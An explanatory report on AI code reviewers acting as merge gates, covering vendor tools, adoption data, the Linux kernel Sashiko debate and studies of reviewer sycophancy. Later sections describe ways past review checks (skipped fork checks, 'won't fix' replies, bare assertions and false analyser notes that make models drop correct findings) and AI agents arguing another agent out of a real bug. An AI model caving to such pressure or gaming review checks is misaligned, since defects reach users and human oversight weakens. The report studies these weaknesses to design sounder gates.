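GitHub's Code Quality gate is simpler than Cloudflare's rules because a single finding at or above the chosen severity blocks the merge. The two companies would treat the versions of the weather dashboard differently if GitHub's service found the same problems and its "Error" meant roughly the same as Cloudflare's "critical".

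| Remaining findings | Cloudflare | GitHub, threshold at Error | GitHub, threshold at Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | Approves | Allows the merge | Blocks |
| Three related warnings | May withdraw its approval | Allows the merge | Blocks |
| One critical finding | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

GitHub's rule is predictable because an author can tell from the list of findings whether the change can merge, without judging whether the warnings add up to a pattern. But neither setting can treat three related warnings differently from one, so an administrator who wants to block the second version of the dashboard also has to block the first.

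Lowering the threshold by one level can greatly increase the number of findings that block a change. In Cloudflare's data, 7,425 findings were critical and 64,961 were critical or warnings, so a gate that also blocked on warnings would have had almost nine times as many findings to block on. The added findings would also be weaker reasons to block, since warnings usually describe less harmful defects, and the reviewer needs to be more certain of a less harmful defect to justify blocking. For most teams, blocking only on the top severity is the sensible place to start.

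A single threshold for all findings ignores the kind of defect and the code it affects. A warning about a missing permission check may deserve to block a change more than a critical finding about an internal report that three people read. Teams that build their own gate can set a separate threshold for each folder or kind of defect.

### Starting with comments

OpenAI's *Review code changes for security* includes a ready-made workflow that runs Codex on each pull request and posts a security report. OpenAI recommends that teams start with advisory comments, then adjust the instructions and review the results before letting the workflow block changes as a required check.

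A team that follows this advice exactly may get less protection than it expects. The workflow has no step that fails when Codex finds a vulnerability, so making it required ensures only that a review has run. A pull request could merge even if Codex reported a serious flaw. The workflow also skips changes from forks, the separate copies of a repository that outsiders usually use to contribute. GitHub treats a skipped check as a pass, so these changes would need no review. To block on findings, the team has to ask Codex for a severity in a fixed format and add a step that fails above a chosen level.

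Anthropic has built the trial period into its product, Claude Ship, which it launched on 23 November 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude Ship*). The suite combines the existing Code Review with two new agents, both in beta. PR Steward fixes failing checks and responds to review comments, and Claude Approvals works out who still has to approve a change.

Claude Approvals follows a policy file that the team keeps in its repository. A rule for the weather dashboard might look like this:

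```yaml
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Storm warnings go out to the public."
    paths: ["alerts/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

The rule for all files in the `alerts` folder requires approval from two people and lets Claude comment but not approve. If several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. Rules can also depend on facts, such as the number of changed lines, or on a model's judgment, such as how risky the change is.

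In "observe" mode, Claude posts the decision it would have made but doesn't enforce it. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* page advises teams to enforce the policy once its decisions match their reviewers', and then to make the check required.

Agreement with human reviewers can be a weak test of a blocking policy. If people approve 95 of every 100 changes, a policy that approved everything would agree with them 95 percent of the time and catch no bugs. A team should look at the disagreements instead, especially the changes that Claude would have approved and a person sent back. It should also check some of the changes that both approved, because people miss bugs too.

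### When a finding sends the change to a person

Most of the rules so far turn a serious finding into a block, but a Claude Approvals policy can make it a reason for human review instead. The team can let Claude approve routine changes only when Code Review passes. A change that fails then has to wait for a person if the rules require an approval. A false finding takes up a colleague's time, but the author doesn't have to fix or formally dismiss it. This may be a better compromise than a comment or a block when the AI reviewer is often wrong about moderately serious defects.

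The compromise depends on a person looking at the change, and Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documentation lists several ways for a change to merge without that. The author can fill one of the seats, so the rule for storm warnings requires only one other person, and a rule with one seat requires nobody else. With no seats, a change written by a bot can merge before any person has seen it. Where GitHub requires one approval, Claude's approval can satisfy that requirement. A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a code review by itself, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed unless the team makes a completed review a condition of the rule. Like any other check, the Claude Approvals check blocks a merge only if the team has made it required.

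In *Claude Approvals*, Mawer (2026) likes the idea but considers the permissive starter policy unsafe because it doesn't protect the files that tell a team's AI agents how to behave. A change to one of these files may look like harmless documentation but can alter how an agent writes code from then on. Mawer proposes that a model's judgment should only add reviewers to a change, never remove them. A risky change that the model misjudges as safe would then still get the usual review, while the opposite mistake would waste a few minutes of a colleague's time.

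That is a good rule for sensitive code, but applying it everywhere would lose some of the time automatic approval is meant to save. A team can recover part of that time by naming safe folders, such as test data, in the policy, so that a fixed rule, rather than a model's guess, reduces the number of reviewers.

PR Steward could change the case for blocking in another way, because comments become almost as effective as blocks if an agent automatically fixes most of the problems raised in them. Under the costs assumed earlier, increasing the share of defects fixed after a comment from 50 to 80 percent would raise the blocking threshold for a $2,000 defect from 16.7 to 50 percent. But the agent may also act on false findings and break working code, as some of the fixes in Farrag's experiment did.

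### How much evidence a rule needs before it blocks

OpenAI and Anthropic don't say how many findings a team should check before it lets a rule block. The number depends on how reliable the rule has to be. To show that a rule is wrong less than 10 percent of the time, as Google requires for comments, a team needs at least 29 correct findings in a row, because a rule that was wrong 10 percent of the time would produce such a run by chance a little less than 5 percent of the time.

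A team needs much less evidence to let a rule block a change when the defects it catches are expensive. If a defect costs $2,000, the rule only has to be right more than 16.7 percent of the time, or one time in six, to justify blocking. If a team checks ten findings and five are right, that is enough evidence, because a rule that was right one time in six would do this well less than 2 percent of the time. Google would consider the same rule far too unreliable even to comment.

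When a rule applies so rarely that a team could wait years for ten findings, the team can write changes to test it. Srikanth suggests trying each new rule on a change that breaks it, a similar change that is safe, and an unrelated change. Three tests can't establish an error rate, but they reveal a rule so broad that it also flags similar safe changes.

A comment-only trial also can't show how people will react to blocks. They may fix more defects, or they may get into the habit of overriding the blocks. The safest way to find out is to enforce the rule in one repository first and compare the results with those from that trial.

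Teams also need a way to stop a rule from blocking changes. A rule that worked well may become less accurate after the code changes or the vendor switches to a new model. Google turns off a check when too many developers call it useless, and Srikanth advises narrowing or removing rules that keep producing noise. Reimann describes how a standard at Cloudflare becomes enforced but not how it loses that status. Teams could simply make a rule comment-only automatically once its share of correct findings falls below the level that justified blocking.

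## What developers do with AI review findings

To decide whether a rule should block a change, a team needs to know how often the rule's findings are right, but few teams have time to check them all by hand. Most companies instead measure something easier, such as how often developers change code after a comment or how people rate the comments. The published figures come mainly from AI reviewers that only comment, so they show what developers do when they are free to ignore a finding.

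### Figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub

Three companies have published usable numbers. Trębacz and colleagues reported OpenAI's in December 2025, and Anthropic released its own in March 2026, after running Code Review internally for months. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* covers Copilot code review, which now does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. None of the three companies gives exact dates for the period it measured.

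| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments that led the author to change code | 52.7% |
| | The same, on pull requests that people wrote | 53% |
| | The same, on pull requests that Codex wrote entirely | 46% |
| | Reactions to comments that were positive | Over 80% |
| Anthropic | Its own pull requests with substantive review comments | 54%, up from 16% |
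| | Findings that its engineers marked incorrect | Under 1% |
| GitHub | Copilot reviews with actionable feedback | 71% |

The rate of code changes is the most informative of these, because an edit takes more effort than a click. But authors also edit code that has no defect. *Everyone insane or what?* (pbonzini, 2026), a comment at LWN, describes a review by the Linux kernel's AI reviewer, Sashiko, that found six things worth changing in pbonzini's patches, including a few small bugs and some places where the code needed better explanatory comments. All six would count as successes in OpenAI's measure, but a missing explanatory comment is hardly a reason to block a merge.

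Authors also leave some real defects alone. The rate of code changes therefore combines three quantities:

change rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

As before, *p* is the chance that a finding is right, and *a* is the chance that the author fixes a real defect after a comment. The new quantity, *w*, is the chance that the author edits the code after a wrong finding. Two imaginary reviewers with nearly the same change rate as OpenAI's show how much reviewers with similar rates can differ. The last row uses the costs assumed earlier and a 90 percent chance that a block leads to a fix.

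| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that are right | 50% | 90% |
| Right findings that lead to a fix | 85% | 55% |
| Wrong findings that lead to an edit | 20% | 30% |
| All findings that lead to a change | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Gain per finding from blocking, for $2,000 defects | −$50 | $570 |

Developers already fix most of what Reviewer A gets right, so letting it block would do little except delay changes and block some wrongly. Reviewer B should block because it is nearly always right but developers often ignore it. A team can have someone judge a random sample of findings to tell which kind of reviewer it has. Fifty findings would be enough to distinguish a reviewer that is right half the time from one that is right nine times in ten.

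The difference between 46 and 53 percent is also hard to interpret. Codex comments on 36 percent of the pull requests it wrote entirely, and developers act on those comments somewhat less often than on its other comments. The reviewer may raise more false alarms on AI-written code, which would be a reason to block it less often, or people may care less about fixing code they didn't write, which would be a reason to block it more often. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is about equally effective on both kinds of code, but acknowledge that the two sets of pull requests differ in other ways.

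A team can't use the change rate to evaluate a gate after switching it on. Once authors have to clear a finding before they can merge, many will edit the code simply to get past it, and the rate will rise even if the findings are no better.

Ratings have a different problem, which is that many people never give one. Anthropic takes the fact that engineers mark under 1 percent of findings wrong as a sign that they largely agree with the findings, which may be true. But if engineers mark only one wrong finding in twenty, nearly 20 percent of findings could be wrong. When experts had to judge every comment in *CodeReviewBench*, they found no real issue behind 39 percent of them, although those comments came from a mix of reviewers on public code. OpenAI's 80 percent has the same weakness as Anthropic's figure, since Trębacz and colleagues don't give the share of comments that drew any reaction.

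A high complaint rate is more informative than a low one. If engineers correctly marked 30 percent of a rule's findings as wrong, the true error rate would be at least 30 percent, but a low complaint rate would not show that the error rate is low.

Anthropic's rise from 16 to 54 percent reflects the volume of comments, not their quality, because an AI reviewer that runs on nearly every pull request will raise this share even if many of its comments are wrong. Volume does put an upper limit on how often a gate could block. Anthropic's reviewer reported findings on 84 percent of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and on 31 percent of those with fewer than 50. A team that blocked on every finding would therefore stop about five in six large changes, which is another reason to block only on the most serious findings.

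One of the small changes, a single line, would have broken authentication for a live service. The reviewer rated it critical, and the engineer fixed it before merging, saying afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. This is a strong reason to run the reviewer, but it does little to justify letting it block changes, because a comment was enough.

GitHub tracks whether developers resolve the issues Copilot raises before they merge, but it hasn't published the rate. It reports that a more advanced model increased positive feedback by 6 percent and made reviews take 16 percent longer. The better feedback probably justifies the delay when reviews only leave comments, because developers can read those whenever they arrive. If the review were a required check, every change would have to wait for it, including the 29 percent where Copilot leaves no comments.

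None of these figures measures how many defects got through. Trębacz and colleagues come closest, reporting that fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI later needed a bug fix, but they give no number. They also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. If people then read code less carefully, more defects could get through without changing any number in the table.

### Speed and quality in 207 open-source projects

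*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects between May 2022 and February 2026. It split each project's history into three periods to compare the project before and after it adopted AI reviewers. The first period ended when a generative AI reviewer first took part. The second began with a simple reviewer based on a large language model (LLM), and the third with an agent that could look up other parts of the project and run tools.

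The projects fell into three groups according to how they adopted the reviewers. The table compares the agent period with the period before any generative AI reviewer. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Group | Share of projects | Pull requests with an AI agent reviewer | Review time, days per 1,000 lines | Pull requests with a warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual adoption | 46% | 36% | 8.5, then 2.5 lower* | 83.8%, then 2.0 points higher |
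| Early, heavy use of LLM reviewers | 22% | 93% | 5.4, then 0.1 lower | 83.6%, then 4.4 points higher* |
| Few LLM reviewers, then rapid use of agents | 32% | 76% | 10.4, then 4.5 lower* | 81.0%, then 2.5 points higher |

Reviews became faster in two of the three groups. The group that started slowest improved most and the fastest group hardly changed, so some of the gain may reflect how much room each had to improve. Projects also chose when to adopt AI reviewers, and other things changed over those four years. Zhong and colleagues present their results as associations, not effects of the reviewers.

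The speed measure complicates the comparison further. It divides the time from opening a pull request to the final decision by the size of the change. A 200-line change that takes one day scores five days per 1,000 lines, while a 1,000-line change that takes two days scores two. In the two groups that got faster, agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes, which would lower the score even if decisions took just as long.

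But size probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Zhong and colleagues also modelled the chance that a review would take more than two days, accounting for the change's initial size. In those two groups, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents were 16 to 48 percent less likely to take that long than reviews by people alone.

The result on quality needs even more care, because Zhong and colleagues looked for six warning signs in the review process rather than counting bugs. These signs included an empty description, more than 500 changed lines, and the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. Most of the increase came from the last of these, which appeared in 16 percent of reviews by people alone, compared with an average of 60 percent of those involving LLM reviewers and 53 percent of those involving agents.

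Any project that runs the same AI reviewer on every pull request will show this sign automatically, even if its human reviewers vary as much as before. Relying on one model may still be risky, since it could miss the same kinds of defect every time, but the figures don't show whether more or fewer defects escaped.

More worryingly, in 75 to 95 percent of reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agents inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then answered with one short comment. In one case the person wrote that they could not reproduce the bug but that the change looked "very reasonable", and the project merged it. This saves time if the agents were right, but if they missed a defect, a person giving a brief approval is unlikely to catch it. A rule that blocks on the agents' findings can't help either, because they didn't report the defect.

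AI review doesn't always save time. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work by Cihan and colleagues, who found that reviews could take longer with an AI reviewer even though developers resolved a high share of its comments.

### Slower merges at companies that use coding agents

A Harvard working paper updated in November 2026 found that companies using AI agents to write code had 23 percent more pull requests, but the time from opening one to merging it rose by 49 percent. Formal requests for changes nearly doubled from a baseline of 13 percent. The paper covers more than 725,000 workers at over 700 companies through August 2026, Cross (2026) reports in *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents*.

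A preliminary paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, possibly an earlier version of the same work, covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, wrote that code quality did not seem to be suffering.

These papers study AI that writes code, so they don't contradict the faster reviews that Zhong and colleagues found. They are still relevant to how well an AI reviewer that blocks changes would work. For example, a reviewer might catch 90 percent of faulty changes and wrongly reject 10 percent of sound ones. If the share of changes with a real fault rose from 13 to 25 percent, the share of its rejections that were correct would rise from 57 to about 75 percent. But a change request doesn't prove that the code has a fault. Reviewers may also have grown more suspicious of AI-written code, and the code itself could be as good as before.

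The longer wait makes blocking more expensive. Cross notes that at some firms one senior engineer had to approve everything. A false block that needs that engineer's attention also delays everyone else in the queue, so it could easily cost more than the $150 assumed earlier.

### Sashiko as a gate in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is a rare example of a project where AI review comments have come to block changes. Kernel developers email their changes, called patches, to a public mailing list, and the maintainer of the relevant part of the kernel decides whether to accept them. In March 2026, Andrew Morton, who maintains the memory-management code, announced that he would not accept patches until authors had "resolved or convincingly refuted" all the questions raised by the AI reviewer Sashiko.

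When other developers objected, Morton defended the rule with his own count of replies to emails in which he had mentioned a Sashiko review. In 22 replies the author agreed the patches needed changes, in 2 the author disagreed, and 1 was unclear. A few more authors said other code needed to change instead, and another 10 to 15 had not yet replied. Morton called this "a really high hit rate" and said the first rule was not to add bugs.

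In the discussion under Stoakes (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory*, Lorenzo Stoakes, who helps maintain the same code, instead counted ten of the unanswered emails as failures and got 22 out of 35, or about 63 percent. That is the share of reviews with at least one correct comment. He estimated that about 50 percent of individual comments were correct.

The difference matters because Morton's rule made authors answer every comment. If a review has two comments and each independently has a 39 percent chance of being right, 63 percent of such reviews will contain at least one correct comment, but authors would still have to refute more comments than they accepted. The replies may also overstate how often Sashiko was right, since the authors were answering the person who would decide whether to take their patches.

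Morton argued that even a 50 percent hit rate justified the time spent checking, and that merging less code with fewer bugs would be a good trade. Under the costs assumed earlier, he is right about any defect that costs more than $500, and a memory bug in the kernel can cost far more than that. But those costs include only $150 for a false block, and Stoakes pointed out that some of Sashiko's claims are so complicated that only experts, who are already overworked, can judge them. If a false block cost $1,000, the threshold would be 57 percent for a $2,000 defect but only 11 percent for a $20,000 one, so Morton's rule would make sense only for severe bugs.

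Roman Gushchin, who develops Sashiko and helps maintain the memory-management code, similarly thought it unreasonable to make authors address everything an AI reviewer raises, but reasonable to make them address critical and high-severity concerns. Stoakes also wanted to focus on those concerns, but to have the maintainers of each area decide which were valid. This would keep most of the benefit of Morton's rule without making authors refute every minor comment.

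Two practical problems would remain. Sashiko can raise new points each time it runs, so a developer who addresses every point may get more on the next version. Morton had suggested leaving 24 hours for each round, so every new false finding could add at least a day. Sashiko also has to apply patches to its own copy of the kernel before reviewing them, and Morton planned to hold back any that failed this step. Stoakes had spent a 13-hour day revising three sets of patches, and two of the sets failed to apply in Sashiko even though they applied correctly to the real code.

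### Findings about somebody else's bug

Some correct findings are also poor reasons to block a change. *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) sorted 466 findings from 204 reviews of memory-management patches by searching for characteristic phrases. About 72 percent concerned the patch itself, 12 percent its interaction with existing code, and 9 percent bugs that existed before the patch. The rest didn't fit any category.

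Findings about old bugs appeared in 19 percent of the reviews, where they made up an average of 28 percent of the text. If authors had to resolve every finding, about one in five would have to deal with a bug they didn't write.

These bugs can be serious. Anthropic's reviewer found an old bug in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, that silently wiped a store of encryption keys. The bug was next to the code under review and already in the main version, so blocking the new change would have delayed that work without protecting anyone from the bug. A comment and a separate bug report are a better response, unless the change makes the old bug easier to trigger.

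### Opposite experiences with the same reviewer

Kernel developers still disagreed about Sashiko two months later. In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (2026) estimated in May that 80 to 90 percent of its findings were false. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that 80 to 90 percent of those he had seen were true, and that he trusted its reviews significantly more than human ones. Neither had counted formally. They may have seen different kinds of code or defined a false finding differently, so a single error rate for the whole kernel would probably mislead both of them.

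Their responses differed as much as their estimates. Kozlowski had stopped reading the reviews, so he would miss even correct comments. The developers of ext4, one of the kernel's file systems, first sent Sashiko's reviews only to the author and the maintainer. According to Tso (2026), in *Re: Stop false review statements*, they found false alarms infrequent enough to start copying the reviews to their whole mailing list. Each part of the kernel makes this choice for itself, which seems sensible when experience varies so much.

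### When a false finding changes correct code

In the LWN comment *False positive identification rate*, iabervon (2026) points out that a convincing false finding can lead a developer to break correct code. This calls into question the usual assumption that false findings only waste time because developers will see that they are wrong and leave the code alone. Another reader called the worry overblown, having not yet seen Sashiko firmly identify a bug and be wrong. In that reader's experience, Sashiko's weaker comments were the ones worded tentatively.

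Even a correct finding can mislead a developer if it comes with a bad fix. calvinowens (2026) writes in *Neat* that Sashiko found a real problem the developer should have caught, but then proposed solutions that the developer "allowed to confuse me". The developer also often found rejecting false findings a useful exercise, though someone short of time might not.

The risk is greater for people who don't know the code well, or who can't merge without satisfying the reviewer. Stoakes worried that a newcomer might repeatedly rewrite a patch to match Sashiko's mistakes until a maintainer told them to stop. In a review of Stoakes's own patches, Sashiko wrongly treated a kernel warning macro as usable as a condition. A compiler would reject code that relied on this mistake, but it would not flag an unnecessary change to the order in which the code takes its locks.

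Blocking could make this worse. In the earlier example, 50 of Reviewer A's 100 findings are right and 50 are wrong. As comments, they lead to about 42 fixes and 10 edits to correct code. Suppose blocking raises the share of real defects that authors fix from 85 to 90 percent, and the share of wrong findings they act on from 20 to 60 percent. The team gains two or three fixes but makes 20 more edits to correct code. If more than one in eight of those extra edits introduces a bug as serious as the defects fixed, blocking does more harm than good, even before counting anyone's time.

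That rate is plausible for edits made without good tests, given how often the models' fixes broke correct programs in Farrag's experiment. Reviewer B is much safer. If blocking raised its rates to the same 90 and 60 percent, the team would get about 31 more fixes and only 3 more edits to correct code.

None of the kernel developers in these discussions names a patch that broke because someone acted on a false finding. One person Newman and colleagues interviewed had seen this happen at their own company, but nobody has measured how common it is. The usual statistics can't show it, because they count a comment followed by an edit as a success even if the edit broke working code. A team could find out by sampling the edits that followed findings and testing whether the original code had the defect.

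## Whether reviewers hold an objection when the author disagrees

An author who thinks a finding is wrong can reply to the reviewer instead of changing the code. If the finding blocks the change, the reviewer's response decides whether the change can merge. If the reviewer never withdraws a finding, every false block stays in place until a person steps in, but authors can clear any block by disagreeing if it always does.

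### Two withdrawal rates

Suppose the reviewer of the weather dashboard objects that `_mean` will crash on an empty list, and the author replies that `daily_report` checks for one first. The reviewer should withdraw the objection. Suppose it also objects that the search box puts the visitor's text straight into a database query, and the author replies, "It's fine, I've done this for years." The text still reaches the query, so the reviewer should keep this objection. If it withdraws both, the two exchanges look the same in the logs.

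To tell them apart, a team needs two rates, measured on the objections that authors dispute. The correct withdrawal rate is the share of wrong objections that the reviewer withdraws. The mistaken withdrawal rate is the share of right objections that it withdraws. Here are two imaginary reviewers whose authors dispute 100 objections, 70 of them right and 30 wrong:

| | Selective reviewer | Indiscriminate reviewer |
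|---|---|---|
| Correct withdrawal rate | 80% (24 of 30) | 50% (15 of 30) |
| Mistaken withdrawal rate | 30% (21 of 70) | 50% (35 of 70) |
| Objections left standing | 49 right, 6 wrong | 35 right, 15 wrong |
| Precision, previously 70% | 89% | 70% |
| Defects let through | 21 | 35 |

Withdrawing objections raises precision whenever the correct withdrawal rate is higher than the mistaken one, as it was for the selective reviewer, even if the withdrawn objections were worth keeping. Of the 45 objections this reviewer withdrew, 21 were right, or 47 percent. The threshold for blocking on $2,000 defects is 16.7 percent, so the reviewer should have kept those 45 objections as a group. To justify withdrawing the 24 wrong ones, it could have withdrawn at most four right ones, a mistaken withdrawal rate of about 6 percent. For $500 defects, where the threshold is 50 percent, its withdrawals were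 narrowly justified.

### What authors say when they disagree

Most authors don't argue with a comment they dislike. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 85 to 87 percent of the review conversations that AI agents started got no follow-up. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* found replies to only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved AI comments. An author facing a block can't stay silent, so a team that turns on blocking should expect many more disputes than it saw with comments.

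The same study sorted 470 of the discussions by what the developer said. In 112, the developer defended the code as a deliberate choice, for example because an alert was supposed to stay on screen until the page reloaded. In 67, the developer called the suggestion incorrect. In another 27, the developer simply disagreed ("I don't think there's a bug here"), and in 12, the developer pointed to a fix the AI had overlooked, such as a check four lines above. In 114, the developer accepted the comment but never marked it as resolved.

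If the author replies that the missing check is four lines up, the reviewer can look there, but a plain denial gives it nothing to verify. A claim that the behavior is deliberate is the hardest to judge, because code seldom shows what its owners wanted.

### Cloudflare's rules for replies

When a Cloudflare engineer pushes a new version of a change, the coordinating agent receives its previous review, its earlier comments on individual lines and the status of each comment thread. Cloudflare gives it these rules:

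| What the author did | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Fixed the problem | Drops the finding and closes the thread |
| Left the problem unfixed | Repeats the finding and keeps the thread open |
| Marked the thread as resolved | Accepts this unless the problem has become materially worse |
| Replied "won't fix" or "acknowledged" | Treats the finding as resolved |
| Replied "I disagree" | Reads the reason, then either resolves the thread or argues back |

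These rules work well for suggestions and minor warnings, because the author has seen the finding and made a choice, and repeating the finding would only annoy them.

Cloudflare's rules for author replies look too lenient for a finding that blocks a merge. Cloudflare mentions no exception for critical findings. If there is none, the search box's author could reply "won't fix", and the next review would have no critical finding left to block on. Replying "acknowledged" would have the same effect, even though an author who writes it may well agree that the defect is real. The reviewer may argue with an author who writes "I disagree" and explains why, so the easiest way to get past it is to give no reason. A count of emergency overrides would also miss merges obtained this way.

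Cloudflare may handle critical findings more strictly in practice. It doesn't report how often its reviewer resolves a disputed thread or argues back. A safer rule would let "won't fix" close the conversation but keep the block until the code changes, the objection turns out to be wrong, or someone other than the author accepts the risk.

### Keeping track of a defect from round to round

To apply that rule, a reviewer has to know whether the defect is still in the code, whatever has happened to the conversation about it. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, built a benchmark called MCR-Bench to test this. It contains 2,269 tasks from merged pull requests in five programming languages, with an average of 3.8 rounds of review. The model sees the current code changes and the discussion so far, and has to list the defects and give each one a state:

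- **New:** a reviewer has raised the defect for the first time in this round.
- **Open:** a reviewer raised it earlier, and the author hasn't fixed it.
- **Resolved:** the author has changed the code to fix it.
- **Reopened:** the author fixed it earlier, but it has come back.

By these definitions, a defect is still open when the code's author replies "won't fix". A language model drafted the correct answers from the human reviewers' comments and the authors' later edits. Zheng and colleagues kept a task only if three separate drafts agreed, and then had two experienced developers check it, with a third to settle disagreements.

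Claude Haiku 4.5 tracked defects best, giving the right state for 79.7 percent of those it found, compared with 72.6 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, 71.2 percent for GPT-5.2 and 44.3 percent for Qwen3 Max. Haiku found 63 percent of all the defects, so it found and correctly labelled only about half. Newer models may do better, but these results are a weak basis for deciding automatically when to lift a block.

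Across the models, about 56 percent of the labelling errors were fixed defects marked as new or open, which would keep blocking a change that the author had already repaired. Another 16 percent were open defects marked as resolved, which would lift the block too early. A further 22 percent confused open defects with new ones, which would do no harm at a gate because both should block.

Zheng and colleagues also had programmers work out why the models missed defects. In 25.1 percent of cases the model had lost track of a defect from an earlier round, and in 15.2 percent it mistook a partial fix for a complete one. Only 6.5 percent came from sycophancy, which here means trusting the developer's word without checking the code.

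That low figure is not very reassuring because MCR-Bench includes only pull requests where the author responded to the review with new code, not those where the author only argued. It also has no state for an objection that the reviewer was right to withdraw, so it can't measure either withdrawal rate.

Forgotten objections are the easier problem to solve, because an ordinary program can list the blocking findings and keep each block in place until a reason to remove it is recorded. The model is then needed only for narrow questions about each finding, such as whether the latest edit fixed it.

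### How easily models change their answers

No published experiment seems to have measured how often a blocking code reviewer withdraws its right findings, and how often its wrong ones, when someone disputes them. In the nearest substitute, *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) asked eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as logic and medicine, then challenged each answer with a different one taken from another model. The first answer was right in about half the cases, and in the rest the challenge gave the correct answer.

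The last two columns below apply the average results to the 100 disputed objections from the earlier example.

| Challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right objections lost, of 70 | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal request to consider another answer, without reasoning | 16.4% | 31.7% | 11 | 74% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 30 | 79% |
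| Formal request with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 32 | 79% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 53 | 89% |

The most effective challenge was an assertion with no reasoning. If a code reviewer reacted the same way, 89 percent of its remaining objections would be right, the same share as for the selective reviewer, but it would let 53 defects through instead of 21. A team that tracked only the precision of the remaining objections couldn't tell the two reviewers apart.

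The exact rates probably don't carry over to code review. The models are old, and a finding with a line number and a failing test gives a reviewer firmer grounds for keeping its objection than a four-option multiple-choice question does. Two patterns seem more likely to carry over. The tone of a reply can matter as much as its content, and models differ widely in how often they back down. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4.1 abandoned 10.2 percent of its correct answers and Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 88.9 percent.

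Small differences in how the author words a disagreement may also matter. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models and found that when a user's objection named the answer they wanted, the share of responses that adopted it rose by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. A reviewer might therefore hold its position when told "you're wrong" but give way when told "you're wrong, this code is safe".

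Gupta and colleagues collected 20 responses to each challenge, because a model that withdraws its objection one time in five will usually pass a single test. An author who wants to merge can keep trying, and if each attempt independently has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 67 percent.

### Claims about code

Two experiments did use code, but the models read the misleading claim before reaching a verdict, not afterwards. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) tested two small models on finding code smells, which are signs of poor design such as an overlong method. When the prompt expressed complete confidence that the code was clean, the models changed 41 to 73 percent of their verdicts, depending on the model and the smell. When the prompt instead appealed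 to authority, saying that a static analysis tool had found no problems, they changed slightly more, 48 to 73 percent.

Both prompts also told the model to answer that the smell was absent, so it changed some of its answers because it was following instructions, not because it was persuaded. Also, few teams would block a merge over a code smell.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested something closer to an author's false explanation. They gave models C and C++ functions to check for vulnerabilities, along with notes from a program analyser, some of which they had made up. Detection of real vulnerabilities fell by up to 19 percentage points when a false note described a missing safety check as present. When a false note described an existing check as missing, the models tended to look for the check and find it, and their accuracy never fell significantly.

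This is a problem in disputes, because an author who contests a finding is almost always claiming that the code is safe. The models tended to accept claims like "The caller already checks this" without verifying them. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points, so a reviewer may gain little from merely reading an author's evidence. The notes in this experiment came from a tool, though, and a model might be more sceptical of an author with an obvious interest in merging.

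Farrag's repeated reviews showed that models also change some verdicts when nobody argues with them. Researchers who tested pushback without accounting for this would mistake random changes for persuasion.

A team can run the missing experiment on its own reviewer, using some findings it knows to be right and others it knows to be wrong. It should answer each finding with a plain denial, a claim of seniority, a false explanation and, where the finding is wrong, the real evidence. It should repeat each exchange several times and include a control in which the reviewer simply looks again. If the reviewer withdraws none of 30 right findings after one kind of reply, it probably withdraws fewer than 10 percent of right findings after replies of that kind. That doesn't prove that it meets the 6 percent limit from the earlier example.

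### When the author is an AI agent

An AI agent that wrote a change may also answer the review, and it can produce a new, well-written argument in every round with almost no effort. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes an exchange between two AI reviewers. One approved a change, and the other raised a concern that Qiu and Gill confirmed was real. The first replied confidently without citing any code, the second gave in, and the final review omitted the bug. An agent defending its own code could send the same reply.

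AI authors can also be too agreeable. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that coding agents that recognised their work was finished started editing again if the prompting continued. Such an agent may rewrite correct code in response to a false finding, when a person who knew the program would have objected. A low number of disputes from AI authors is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer is accurate.

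A team can reduce both problems by telling the author's agent to reproduce a defect before editing anything, and by allowing it one reply to each blocking finding. If the two agents still disagree, more rounds mostly give the reviewer more chances to drop its objection.

### Requiring new evidence

One remedy is to let a reviewer withdraw a blocking finding only when the author supplies evidence the reviewer hadn't considered. Qiu and Gill tried a version of this in which an agent that disagreed with a finding had to cite code that contradicted it or admit to having only a general concern. If it admitted this, the other agent had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the bug.

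On 100 pull requests, the rule raised the pair's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.457 to 0.533. A single reviewer scored 0.495, so two agents discussing a review without the rule did worse than one reviewer alone. The real benefit may be smaller, because Qiu and Gill designed the rule after studying failures on the same benchmark, and the score treats human reviewers' comments as the correct answers.

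Fahad and colleagues also got better results with a revised prompt that labelled the user's claim as unverified and made the model list what it saw in the code before deciding. The models still changed 12 to 46 percent of their verdicts, which is too many for a reviewer that can block changes.

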